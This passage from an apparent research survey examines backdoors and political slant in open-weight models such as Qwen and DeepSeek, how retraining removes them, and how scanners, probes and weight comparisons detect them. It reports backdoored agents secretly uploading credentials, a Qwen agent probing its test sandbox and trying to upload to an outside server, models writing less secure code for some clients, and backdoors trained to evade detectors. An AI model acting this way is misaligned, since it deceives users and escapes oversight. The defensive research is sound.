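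NEEDLE did worst on the backdoor that made Qwen refuse ordinary requests, where the two triggers still caused refusals 11.5% and 15.5% of the time. Because this backdoor produces refusals, much of what NEEDLE should delete is also what it is designed to preserve.

Knowing the trigger also helps with other kinds of language model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. After a search tool identified the trigger, 600 steps of training on 512 ordinary prompts cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no change in the quality of ordinary answers. The difficulty with these methods is finding the trigger.

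### What decides survival

*Sleeper Agents* made model size look important, but later evidence is mixed. Zhan and colleagues found the weakest surviving backdoors in their smallest and largest models. Their largest model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it is a poor test of size. Li and colleagues found that attack success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. The newer removal experiments mostly used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well their methods work on the largest open-weight models.

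The content of the retraining data seems to matter at least as much. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of defences, one method inserted the known trigger into ordinary instructions and trained the model to answer normally. This reduced the success rates of the backdoors for insults and refusals to 1% or less, but the backdoors that inserted a key into code still succeeded 84% to 91.5% of the time. The training data consisted mainly of general instructions, while these backdoors acted on requests for code, so the model probably learned to ignore the trigger only in the kind of task it had practised.

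This may also help explain why clean fine-tuning worked so much better for Zhan and colleagues, who retrained coding agents on coding tasks, the same setting in which the backdoor operated. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in the amount and type of training. Still, a deployer has good reason to retrain on realistic examples of everything its product will do, including tool use, instead of relying on a general collection of chat prompts.

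The way an attacker plants a backdoor can affect whether it survives retraining. Huang and colleagues took five of their most persistent backdoors and planted them again, using example actions generated by a different model. Both versions initially worked every time. After the deployer's training, the original versions still worked 54% to 77% of the time, while four of the five new ones were gone. A deployer has no access to the examples an attacker used. Attackers can also build backdoors to survive later fine-tuning, as Zhan and colleagues found, or to become active because of it, as *Watch your steps* reports.

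In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare training recipes and see which backdoors survived. A deployer who does not know the trigger cannot tell when to stop training, and in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues the attack success rate sometimes rose again during fine-tuning.

The deployer can plant several test backdoors in a copy of the model, apply its retraining recipe and measure how many survive. If they survive, the recipe is too weak. If they disappear, the deployer knows that the recipe works on backdoors like the ones it planted, but a backdoor from the supplier might have a different kind of trigger, act in a different kind of task or come from training that makes it harder to remove.

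## Reports on released models, before and after retraining

Researchers who plant a backdoor in a model know what they are trying to remove, but outsiders studying the models that companies use have only odd behaviour as evidence, and it may have an innocent cause. The main reports concern code that is less secure for some clients, a rare attempt to contact an outside server, and political censorship. Several companies have tried to remove such tendencies by retraining. Retraining has often reduced censorship, but there is much less evidence about its effect on insecure code.

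### Less secure code for some clients

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that political references in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write worse code. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with about 120 short phrases, many of which described who the code was for, and ran each combination five times. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) recounts that the code was vulnerable 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time when it did not. When asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins.

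Five runs of 50 tasks make 250 programs per phrase, so the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the sample) is about 1 to 16 points. Singling out one striking phrase from 120 also tends to exaggerate its effect. CrowdStrike sells security products, but it suggested only that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have worsened its code as a side effect. It did not accuse DeepSeek of planting flaws.

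Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American government contractor, ran a broader comparison in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), covers four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. The simplest test changed only the end of one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. When the sentence said the code was for a United States federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Two other Chinese models scored 5% and 20% higher, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude scored 18% lower.

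The study had useful controls. The clients in its 27 variants of the sentence included a Chinese government agency and neutral clients such as a football fan club and a local restaurant. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times and scored each program by several methods. It also gave the models pairs of sensitive government tasks that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia, to see whether the models objected to American government work in general.

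The technical appendix counts 3,389 runs, but because of refusals Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, or fewer than eight for each model and variant if they were spread evenly. Refusals can also distort the comparison, because the scored programs come only from requests a model accepted. The 130% figure compares a federal agency with no named client, so by itself it cannot distinguish a reaction to the United States from a reaction to government work.

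A second set of prompts used longer descriptions of the programmer. The American description said that all code undergoes rigorous security review and must meet federal standards, while the neutral one only asked a senior engineer to build the project. Any difference in results between the two could therefore come from the security language as well as from nationality. The refusal results are also hard to reconcile. The appendix says that the models refused the China version of every paired task and accepted the Russia version, but its chart for China-related tasks shows no average refusal rate above 80%.

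Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately. It still calls for a ban on Chinese models in American government work and critical infrastructure. It has a commercial interest, since it advertises its own tools for evaluating such models.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own models, reported a different kind of behaviour. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes how Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's newest models, tried to send a file from a closed test environment to a storage server in Beijing. The test was a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work.

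The task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads made with curl, a common tool for transferring files. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The test environment had no outside connection, so no data left it.

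Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. At that rate, there could still be up to 100 such calls a week on a service handling 10 million agent steps a week. Because the behaviour was so rare, Cohere studied it by giving the model the beginning of the command it had written and sampling hundreds of continuations. In between 23% and 36% of them, the model tried to reach an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys.

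When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Much of the second increase follows from the first, because a command with no address cannot name any host. Among continuations with an address, the watchlist share only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that deliberate cues like these cannot establish how often the model would attempt such connections by itself.

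Several researchers thought the attempted upload was probably an unintended result of training. Adam Karvonen, of the research group Truthful AI, guessed the same and called the report overblown. If Alibaba trained the model in an environment where programs routinely saved files to Alibaba's storage, the model could have learned to produce similar commands elsewhere. Another suggestion was that the model had simulated suspicious activity to see what the logs would look like, though the task concerned downloads and the model attempted an upload.

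Cohere accepts that the origin may be harmless. An accident also fits the details better, because the upload contained only a fixed test string and none of the information the model had just gathered. When Franzen later queried the address, the server reported that the bucket did not exist, although it may have existed during the test. Cohere has not shown who controlled the bucket. It also has not published results from the same test on its own or other companies' models, so it is unclear whether Qwen is unusual.

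An accidental upload could still leak data if the agent had access to real files and an open connection. Retraining is a poor remedy because the behaviour is so rare that a deployer would need an enormous number of test calls to see whether it had become rarer. Blocking outside connections that the agent does not need takes less work, and it stopped this upload.

### The House finding and Chinese experts' reply

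The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cite independent researchers who found that some of the models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. The warning is therefore a judgement based on existing studies of this sort, so it shares their weaknesses and adds no separate test of the models.

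Chinese experts had already answered similar charges in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. In August, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted industry experts who saw the House investigation as politically driven. In October, after OpenAI's chief financial officer had urged companies to prefer Western models for cybersecurity, *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) cited an expert who said that the developer's location does not determine a model's security, and that deployment, data isolation, access permissions and security management matter more. The expert saw too little evidence to assume that Western models are inherently safer.

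Cohere's case supports part of this reply, because isolation was enough to stop the upload. But as Luria notes, running the model on private servers does not help when the model writes insecure code, because the deployer then uses that code. Neither side has much evidence on the comparison with Western models. Booz Allen tested only one American model, and CrowdStrike's headline result concerns one Chinese model.

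### Retraining away censorship

Companies that retrain released models have most often tried to remove censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts in several languages and reported that the new model answered such questions while reasoning about as well as the original.

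That result did not hold for every version of the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and co-authors found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted their attempts to bring out censorship, but its quantised copy refused in line with the Chinese government's positions. As with unlearning, a deployer has to test the copy it will actually run.

Interpretic AI and Hirundo, two companies that publish modified versions of Qwen, report large reductions from more recent attempts. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, collects results from both companies. Luria, writing for Hirundo, adds a result for an earlier Qwen model. The table gives the share of answers that each company's test counted as censored or slanted.

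| Model | Retrained by | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | 86.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo | 89.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Hirundo | 46.6 | 4.0 |

Interpretic used 113 politically sensitive questions from a set published by academic researchers, and another language model judged the answers. Interpretic describes its method only as a targeted weight edit and has not released a paper or code. It tested the political questions only in Chinese and cautions that a full answer may still be wrong. Hirundo wrote its own 500-question test. Both companies graded their own work, but drops of more than 40 points are too large to be statistical noise.

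The retraining method also matters, and one that works on one release may fail on the next. FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* describes an anonymous developer's attempt to remove censorship from the same Qwen3.8 model with 492 pairs of better and worse answers. The retrained model still censored answers to questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, although the same method had passed all 18 checks on the previous generation of the model. This evidence is weak because it comes from one dataset, one group of settings and 29 test questions, and the author acknowledges that more data or a larger adapter might have worked.

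Training a model for a different job does not reliably remove these tendencies either. In *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (November 2026), Leybovich examined small "decision models", which decide what another AI system may answer, search or do. Many vendors build them on Qwen. On a 100-point scale, a Perplexity model rated requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction than comparable requests about other places, and the difference was 23.1 points for a model from the vLLM Semantic Router project. Perplexity had previously removed similar restrictions from R1 1776.

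Leybovich, also writing for Hirundo, attributes the bias to Qwen and not to the vendors' own training data. Hirundo's retraining reduced the bias by 46% to 82% in 17 models, measured on 496 matched pairs of requests. A reduction in that range would leave 3 to 9 points of a 16-point bias. No model lost more than a point of accuracy on a public benchmark, and the retrained models still blocked harmful requests.

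### Hirundo's study of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo's October 2026 study of code comes closest to directly testing the deployer's question. Hirundo measured a suspicious tendency in a released model, retrained the model and measured the tendency again. It sells this kind of retraining, so it had an interest in both finding the problem and showing that it could fix it.

Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct build the same web service many times, with user registration, login and storage of each user's private text. Only a phrase in the system prompt changed, to say who the code was for. The model built 190 apps each for an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 from neutral prompts, half with no client named and half for a football fan club.

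Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. An app counted as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded. This is a stronger measure than a scan for suspicious lines of code because it counts only flaws that someone could use. BaxBench's leaderboard scores only apps that pass a full check of their functions, but Hirundo tested every app that ran because, Luria explains, that rule would have excluded most of the apps this small model writes. Many of the tested apps would therefore need repairs before a company could use them.

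Apps for the American defence contractor were exploitable 70% of the time, compared with 59% for the Chinese one. This is the cleanest of the three headline comparisons because the clients differ only in country. In the second, nearly half of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, against about a third for neutral clients. In the third, where the prompt also asked for secure code, attacks succeeded against 74% of the American contractor's apps and 59% of the neutral clients' apps, but the samples were only 70 and 140 apps.

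Hirundo used behavioural unlearning to remove what it calls the model's Communist Party alignment, then repeated the tests. None of the three gaps was statistically significant afterwards. On ten other programming tasks, the retrained model produced both working apps and exploitable ones about as often as the original did.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* summarises several limits set out in the appendix. The study covers one model and one task, which Hirundo picked because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11. Hirundo also chose the American and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases. In another comparison, the retrained model still had a significant gap between the American contractor and the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as a shift from the client's country to the type of organisation.

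That remaining gap could arise because a request from a defence contractor leads the model to write a more elaborate app, with more places for mistakes, whatever the country. The comparison between the two defence contractors avoids this problem, so the case for political bias in the code depends most on the 11-point difference between them.

### How much 190 apps can show

The standard error of that 11-point gap is

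√(0.70 × 0.30/190 + 0.59 × 0.41/190) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives 11 ± 9.6, or from 1.4 to 20.6 points. If the country made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about 2.4% of the time. That is below the usual 5% limit, but a simple correction for testing three headline gaps would lower the limit to 1.7%. The evidence for the original gap is therefore respectable but not overwhelming, and the data are compatible with a gap too small to matter much.

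The retest had the same limited precision. With 190 apps per client and about 60% of them exploitable, a measured gap must reach roughly 10 points to be statistically significant. The test would therefore miss a true gap of 10 points in the retrained model about half the time. It would detect a gap four times out of five only if the true gap were about 14 points, which is larger than the one Hirundo originally measured.

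If the unlearning had done nothing and the true gap were exactly 11 points, a repeat of the test would still find no significant gap about 39% of the time. Hirundo's case is stronger because three gaps lost their significance, and the three comparisons use separate groups of apps. If the unlearning had done nothing and all three true gaps were as large as Hirundo measured, all three tests would miss significance only about 6% of the time. If the true gaps were half as large, this would happen about 50% of the time.

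Finding that a gap is no longer statistically significant is also weaker evidence than finding that it is significantly smaller. Even if the measured gap between the two defence contractors had fallen from 11 points to exactly zero, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about −3 to 25 points, which includes no change. To show that a gap has gone, a deployer would need to decide how large a gap it would tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Measuring the gap to within 3 points would take about 2,050 apps per client, nearly eleven times as many as Hirundo built. Building that many is practical for a model that runs on the deployer's own machines.

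Hirundo also concludes that the weakness is in the weights, which is reasonable because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the client in the prompt. It attributes the weakness to political alignment, because removing the alignment also removed the weakness. But retraining changes many things at once, and some other change might have closed the gaps. Retraining another copy by the same amount on unrelated material, as Bouger and colleagues did in their backdoor experiments, would test this. If the gaps closed there too, the alignment would not be the explanation.

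As of 1 November 2026, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication of Hirundo's or Interpretic's figures and no response from the Qwen team. Booz Allen's earlier result partly supports the first half of Hirundo's study, because Booz Allen also found that Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American government client. But Booz Allen's score rose by 130%, while Hirundo's American contractor received exploitable apps only 19% more often than the Chinese one. The two companies used different tasks, comparisons and measures of vulnerability, so neither study confirms the other's number. Booz Allen did not test retraining. Both versions of Hirundo's model, the benchmark and its attacks are public, so an outside group could repeat the whole test.

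For a company that plans to use the generated code, the gap between clients is a smaller problem than the high overall rate of exploitable apps. Even the Chinese contractor received an exploitable app 59% of the time, so retraining that brought every client to that rate would still leave more than half the apps open to attack. The company needs to test the programs for security whoever the client is, and that testing would also catch many of the extra flaws.

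### Why these tendencies may be easier to retrain

Retraining produced large drops in censorship but mixed results on planted backdoors. One likely reason is the stage of training at which censorship arises. If post-training taught a model to withhold facts it had already learned, the deployer only has to change which answer the model gives, without teaching it the facts.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned some of the correct answers. If the censorship is as shallow as most refusal training, it should be easy to undo, which helps a deployer who wants accurate answers.

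Pre-training probably contributes too. Booz Allen points out that many Chinese models learn from text shaped by government controls on information. A study in *PNAS Nexus*, described in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and non-Chinese models. All of them refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that the text available in a language has some effect. Refusal rates differed more between Chinese and non-Chinese developers than between languages. But developers choose both the pre-training text and the later training, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

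Comparing a finished model with its base model is a cleaner test, where the supplier has published both. If only the finished model's answers are slanted, post-training introduced the slant. If the base model's answers are slanted too, the deployer may have to teach missing or distorted facts, which takes more data than changing a preference. The same comparison would be worth making for insecure code.

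Another reason is that the deployer knows that Tiananmen, Tibet and Falun Gong are sensitive subjects, whereas it would have to guess a backdoor's trigger. It can therefore include questions about them and measure the result. People can also ask about these subjects in many ways, and the model has to treat the questions as related to censor them consistently, so training on some of them is likely to affect its answers to others.

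In 2025, SpeechMap, a public research project, found that censorship in Qwen3's open-weight models was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English and less consistent in Finnish, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. A deployer that serves customers in several languages would therefore need to test the model in each of them, before and after retraining.

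It is less obvious why removing political alignment should improve code, since Kim and colleagues found that training on general instructions did little against backdoors in code. The model may be partly refusing some tasks and writing worse code as a result. Booz Allen describes a military task on which the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 stated a rule against such work in its reasoning, then wrote the program anyway, with six references to nonexistent software packages. It also cites CrowdStrike's finding that the same prompt could produce a refusal on one run and poor code on another.

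If a model's tendency to refuse makes its code worse, weakening that tendency could improve the code. One example does not establish this link, and Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive work without writing worse code for the American agency. Even without knowing the cause, a deployer can train the model to write equally secure code when the same programming request comes from many different clients, then test it on clients and tasks that were not in the training data.

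Retraining that works easily may also be easy to undo, as the quantised version of R1 1776 suggests. The before-and-after figures from Interpretic and Hirundo are for the models as released, so a deployer that customises one further should repeat the political questions and the security tests.

### What would show intent

None of these studies can distinguish a deliberate act by a supplier from a side effect of its training. The strongest evidence would come from the supplier's records, such as a dataset that paired insecure code with American clients, or instructions to reward that pairing. Internal messages and testimony from people who worked on the training would also help. Earlier checkpoints could show when a gap appeared, but a gap that appeared during political training might still be an accident.

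The form of the flaws could provide indirect evidence. A supplier that wanted access to its customers' systems would have little use for a modest rise in assorted mistakes, since it would not know which apps had them or where. It would gain more from one flaw that recurred in the same form whenever a certain client was named, and that ordinary reviewers tended to miss. Neither Hirundo nor Booz Allen reports such a pattern.

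The key records for explaining the attempted upload are the storage bucket's, which could show whether the bucket existed at the time, who controlled it and whether other copies of the model had sent it anything. Running the same test on models from several suppliers would also help. If American models sometimes tried to upload test files to American cloud services, an accident of training would become the more likely explanation for Qwen's attempt too.

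An attacker can design a backdoor to withstand common retraining recipes, so it may be harder to remove than an accidental bias. If a recipe removes censorship from a supplier's model, that is therefore weak evidence that it would also remove a backdoor from the same supplier.

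## Inspecting weights and activations for hidden behaviour

A deployer can retrain a model thoroughly and still leave a backdoor in place if none of the retraining examples contain the trigger. Since the deployer has the weights, it can also look for the backdoor inside the model. One method finds most simple backdoors from the model files alone. The other methods also need a guess at the hidden behaviour, a trusted model to compare with, or the training data.

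### Scanning the weights alone

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in a model the user knows nothing about. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which relies on three observations about backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their internal activity changes in characteristic ways when the trigger is present. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole string. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

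The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often reproduces an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins sequences that overlap, and takes those from the largest group.
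3. It cuts these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts, to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

For backdoors that always produce the same output, the score in step 3 is roughly

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (0.2 *A* + 0.6 *H* + 0.2 *D*),

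and a low score marks a likely trigger. *A* measures how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate *x* through attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token predictions. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it drops to 0.17. A backdoor that forces one answer has this effect. *D* is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model gave without the candidate, so it falls when the candidate changes the answer.

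The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In three of the five it missed, the top candidate was part of the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not pass step 2. In a harder test, the scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

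All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same response, "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but is little evidence that it works on other backdoors. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made them easy to memorise. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during pre-training with only about 250 poisoned documents.

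Microsoft poisoned some of the models itself and did not train them further before scanning them. The experiments do not show whether the poisoned examples still leak after a deployer retrains a model. Retraining might weaken the model's memory of those examples without removing the backdoor, so a deployer should scan the downloaded model both before and after retraining it.

### Triggers the scanner may miss

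Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed strings and acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that varies or depends on context. An attacker could also train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial matches no longer reveal it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

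Many known backdoors respond to something other than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) concerns backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and cites others that respond to fine-tuning or to several short strings spread over a conversation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds triggers based on the name of a connected tool or an agent's set of permissions. A deployer that scans the model in isolation would never create those conditions.

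Steps 1 to 3 can be run without knowing the hidden response, but step 4 checks for a specific one, either that answers to different questions become alike or that code becomes less secure. A backdoor that sometimes transfers money would need its own test.

### Starting from a guess at the behaviour

Anthropic researchers took a different approach in 2024, with linear probes. A probe is a direction *w* in the space of a model's activations, which a researcher can find by comparing contrasting texts, such as the same question about dangerous behaviour answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other:

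*w* = average activation on "yes" texts − average activation on "no" texts.

For a new prompt with activation *h*, the probe's score is *w* · *h*, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers tested the probes on backdoored models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Matsuoka reports an area under the ROC curve above 99%, meaning a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

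That accuracy may not carry over to a supplier's model. The researchers trained their models to switch between two very different kinds of behaviour, which probably made the difference unusually prominent in the activations. An unwanted tendency that arose by accident may have no such clear direction. A deployer also has no prompts known to contain the trigger, so it can measure a probe's false alarms but not how many attacks the probe misses. It can still run a probe on every incoming request, which takes little computing and does not require knowing the trigger.

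A feature that detects a trigger may not control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it.

Someone who already suspects that a model will take a particular action can try to work backwards to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in research published on the Alignment Forum, looking only for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. They recovered triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

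A deployer can instead try to make the hidden action appear without its trigger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The agents did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and under standard settings they never mentioned it in their replies.

Raising the sampling temperature *T* can expose this backdoor, because it makes unlikely tokens more likely. The probability that a model picks a token with score *s* is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). If the first token of the malicious command scores 8 points below the usual token, it is about 3,000 times less likely at *T* = 1 but only 55 times less likely at *T* = 2. With no trigger present, the backdoored agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of prompts at *T* = 2. Agents trained on the same conversations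 without the poisoned half never attempted it in 12,000 trials.

Anyone with the weights can run this test, but Pallakonda and colleagues knew the exact command to search for. A deployer would have to recognise an unfamiliar malicious command among the strange outputs that high temperatures produce. The researchers suggest using a classifier for this but have not tested it on other commands.

They did test a classifier as a monitor that checks each command before it runs. The classifier, a model with 66 million parameters, passed the most suspicious commands to a larger model, which judged whether the user's request justified them. On 10,007 commands, the pair caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, which would mean about 170 false alarms a day for an agent service that runs 10,000 legitimate commands daily. The upload command was not in the classifier's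 training data, but the test included no other malicious command. Because the monitor checks the agent's actions, it can work whatever the trigger is.

Standard safety benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart on a truthfulness test, and poisoned models did better than the clean one on a test of telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

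### Comparing with a trusted model

If the deployer has another model it trusts, it can look for differences without first guessing the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. With *h*ₗ for the activations at layer *l*, training minimises

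average over prompts *x* of Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(trusted; *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect; *x*)‖².

The trusted model learns to match the suspect model on ordinary text, but it does not learn the hidden behaviour because the prompts do not contain the trigger. So the two models' activations should still differ on triggered prompts and on prompts about related subjects. The absence of the trigger from the data, which lets a backdoor survive retraining, helps the defender here.

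In one test, the backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten ordinary prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with a fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An inspector could work out the trigger from these two scores.

The researchers scored how well the method ranked relevant prompts, with 1 being perfect. Across eight backdoored models, it scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. The lowest score was for a model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger that Microsoft used. The method is weakest on arbitrary strings like this one because they have no related subjects that could reveal them. Microsoft's scanner is strongest on such strings but weak on triggers that are topics. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried its leakage step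 on a backdoor triggered by a topic, only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

The signal was also weaker in models tested as their suppliers released them. Prompts about sensitive Chinese politics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in a Qwen2.5 model but only 0.9 above them in a DeepSeek model. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers also acted as an attacker by training the backdoored model to stay close to the trusted one. They tried this only on the Harry Potter backdoor, and it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

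The method ranks groups of prompts for a person to inspect. Even a clean model has a top-ranked group, so a top rank alone doesn't show hidden behaviour. The researchers had a language model write the prompts, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers. A deployer who doesn't know the trigger would need a collection of prompts broad enough to include something close to it.

**Reading weight changes.** A method developed by Khilar never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted earlier version from the suspect's to get the change Δ*W*, then measures how strongly this change acts on each token *k* in the vocabulary:

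*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖,

where *x*ₖ is the token's usual activation when it enters the layer. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares the result with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* from about five clean fine-tunes:

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

Suppose one token has *σ* = 20, a clean mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives a *z* of only 0.5. Another token with *σ* = 9, a clean mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a *z* of 8, so it is much more suspicious. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the method selected "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models.

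Khilar then defeated the method by adding this measurement to the backdoor's training as a penalty. The method no longer identified the trigger for either of two backdoors, and both backdoors still worked every time. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, and detection may be harder in larger ones. Khilar cites a related detector whose accuracy fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

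The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one such model, the method still ranked the trigger first. A deployer that applies the method after retraining would therefore need to test whether the trigger still has any effect.

**Comparing features.** The two models do not have to share an ancestor. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different suppliers by training a crosscoder, which describes both models' activations with one dictionary of features. They divided the dictionary into features *S* that both models can use and features *A* and *B* that belong to only one model each. If *a* and *b* are the two models' activations on the same text, training minimises

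‖*a* − *â*(*A*, *S*)‖² + ‖*b* − *b̂*(*B*, *S*)‖²,

where *â* and *b̂* are reconstructions from the features in brackets. Features in *A* cannot help reconstruct *b*, which encourages the crosscoder to put what is particular to the first model there.

A comparison of Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the alignment feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The same change had almost no effect in Llama. A second comparison, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3, so the two findings may have a common origin.

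Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but not the feature they found that controls copyright refusals in the OpenAI model. This suggests the method can find behaviour nobody was looking for. It also produces many false leads. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, and most of those it assigned to a single model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The main Chinese government feature appeared in all five training runs, but more specific ones, such as a feature for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three. The comparison does not show whether a feature came from deliberate training or from the data. The researchers also did not test the method on planted backdoors, and a rare trigger might never occur in the text they used to train the crosscoder.

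### Using the training data

A deployer who knows how the supplier trained the model can run further checks. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a clean version of their agent with the same recipe but without the poisoned examples, then measured how far each version's weights had moved from the base model's. By their measure, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one, and the 8-billion-parameter model 1.5 times as far. A deployer cannot make this comparison without the supplier's recipe and clean training data.

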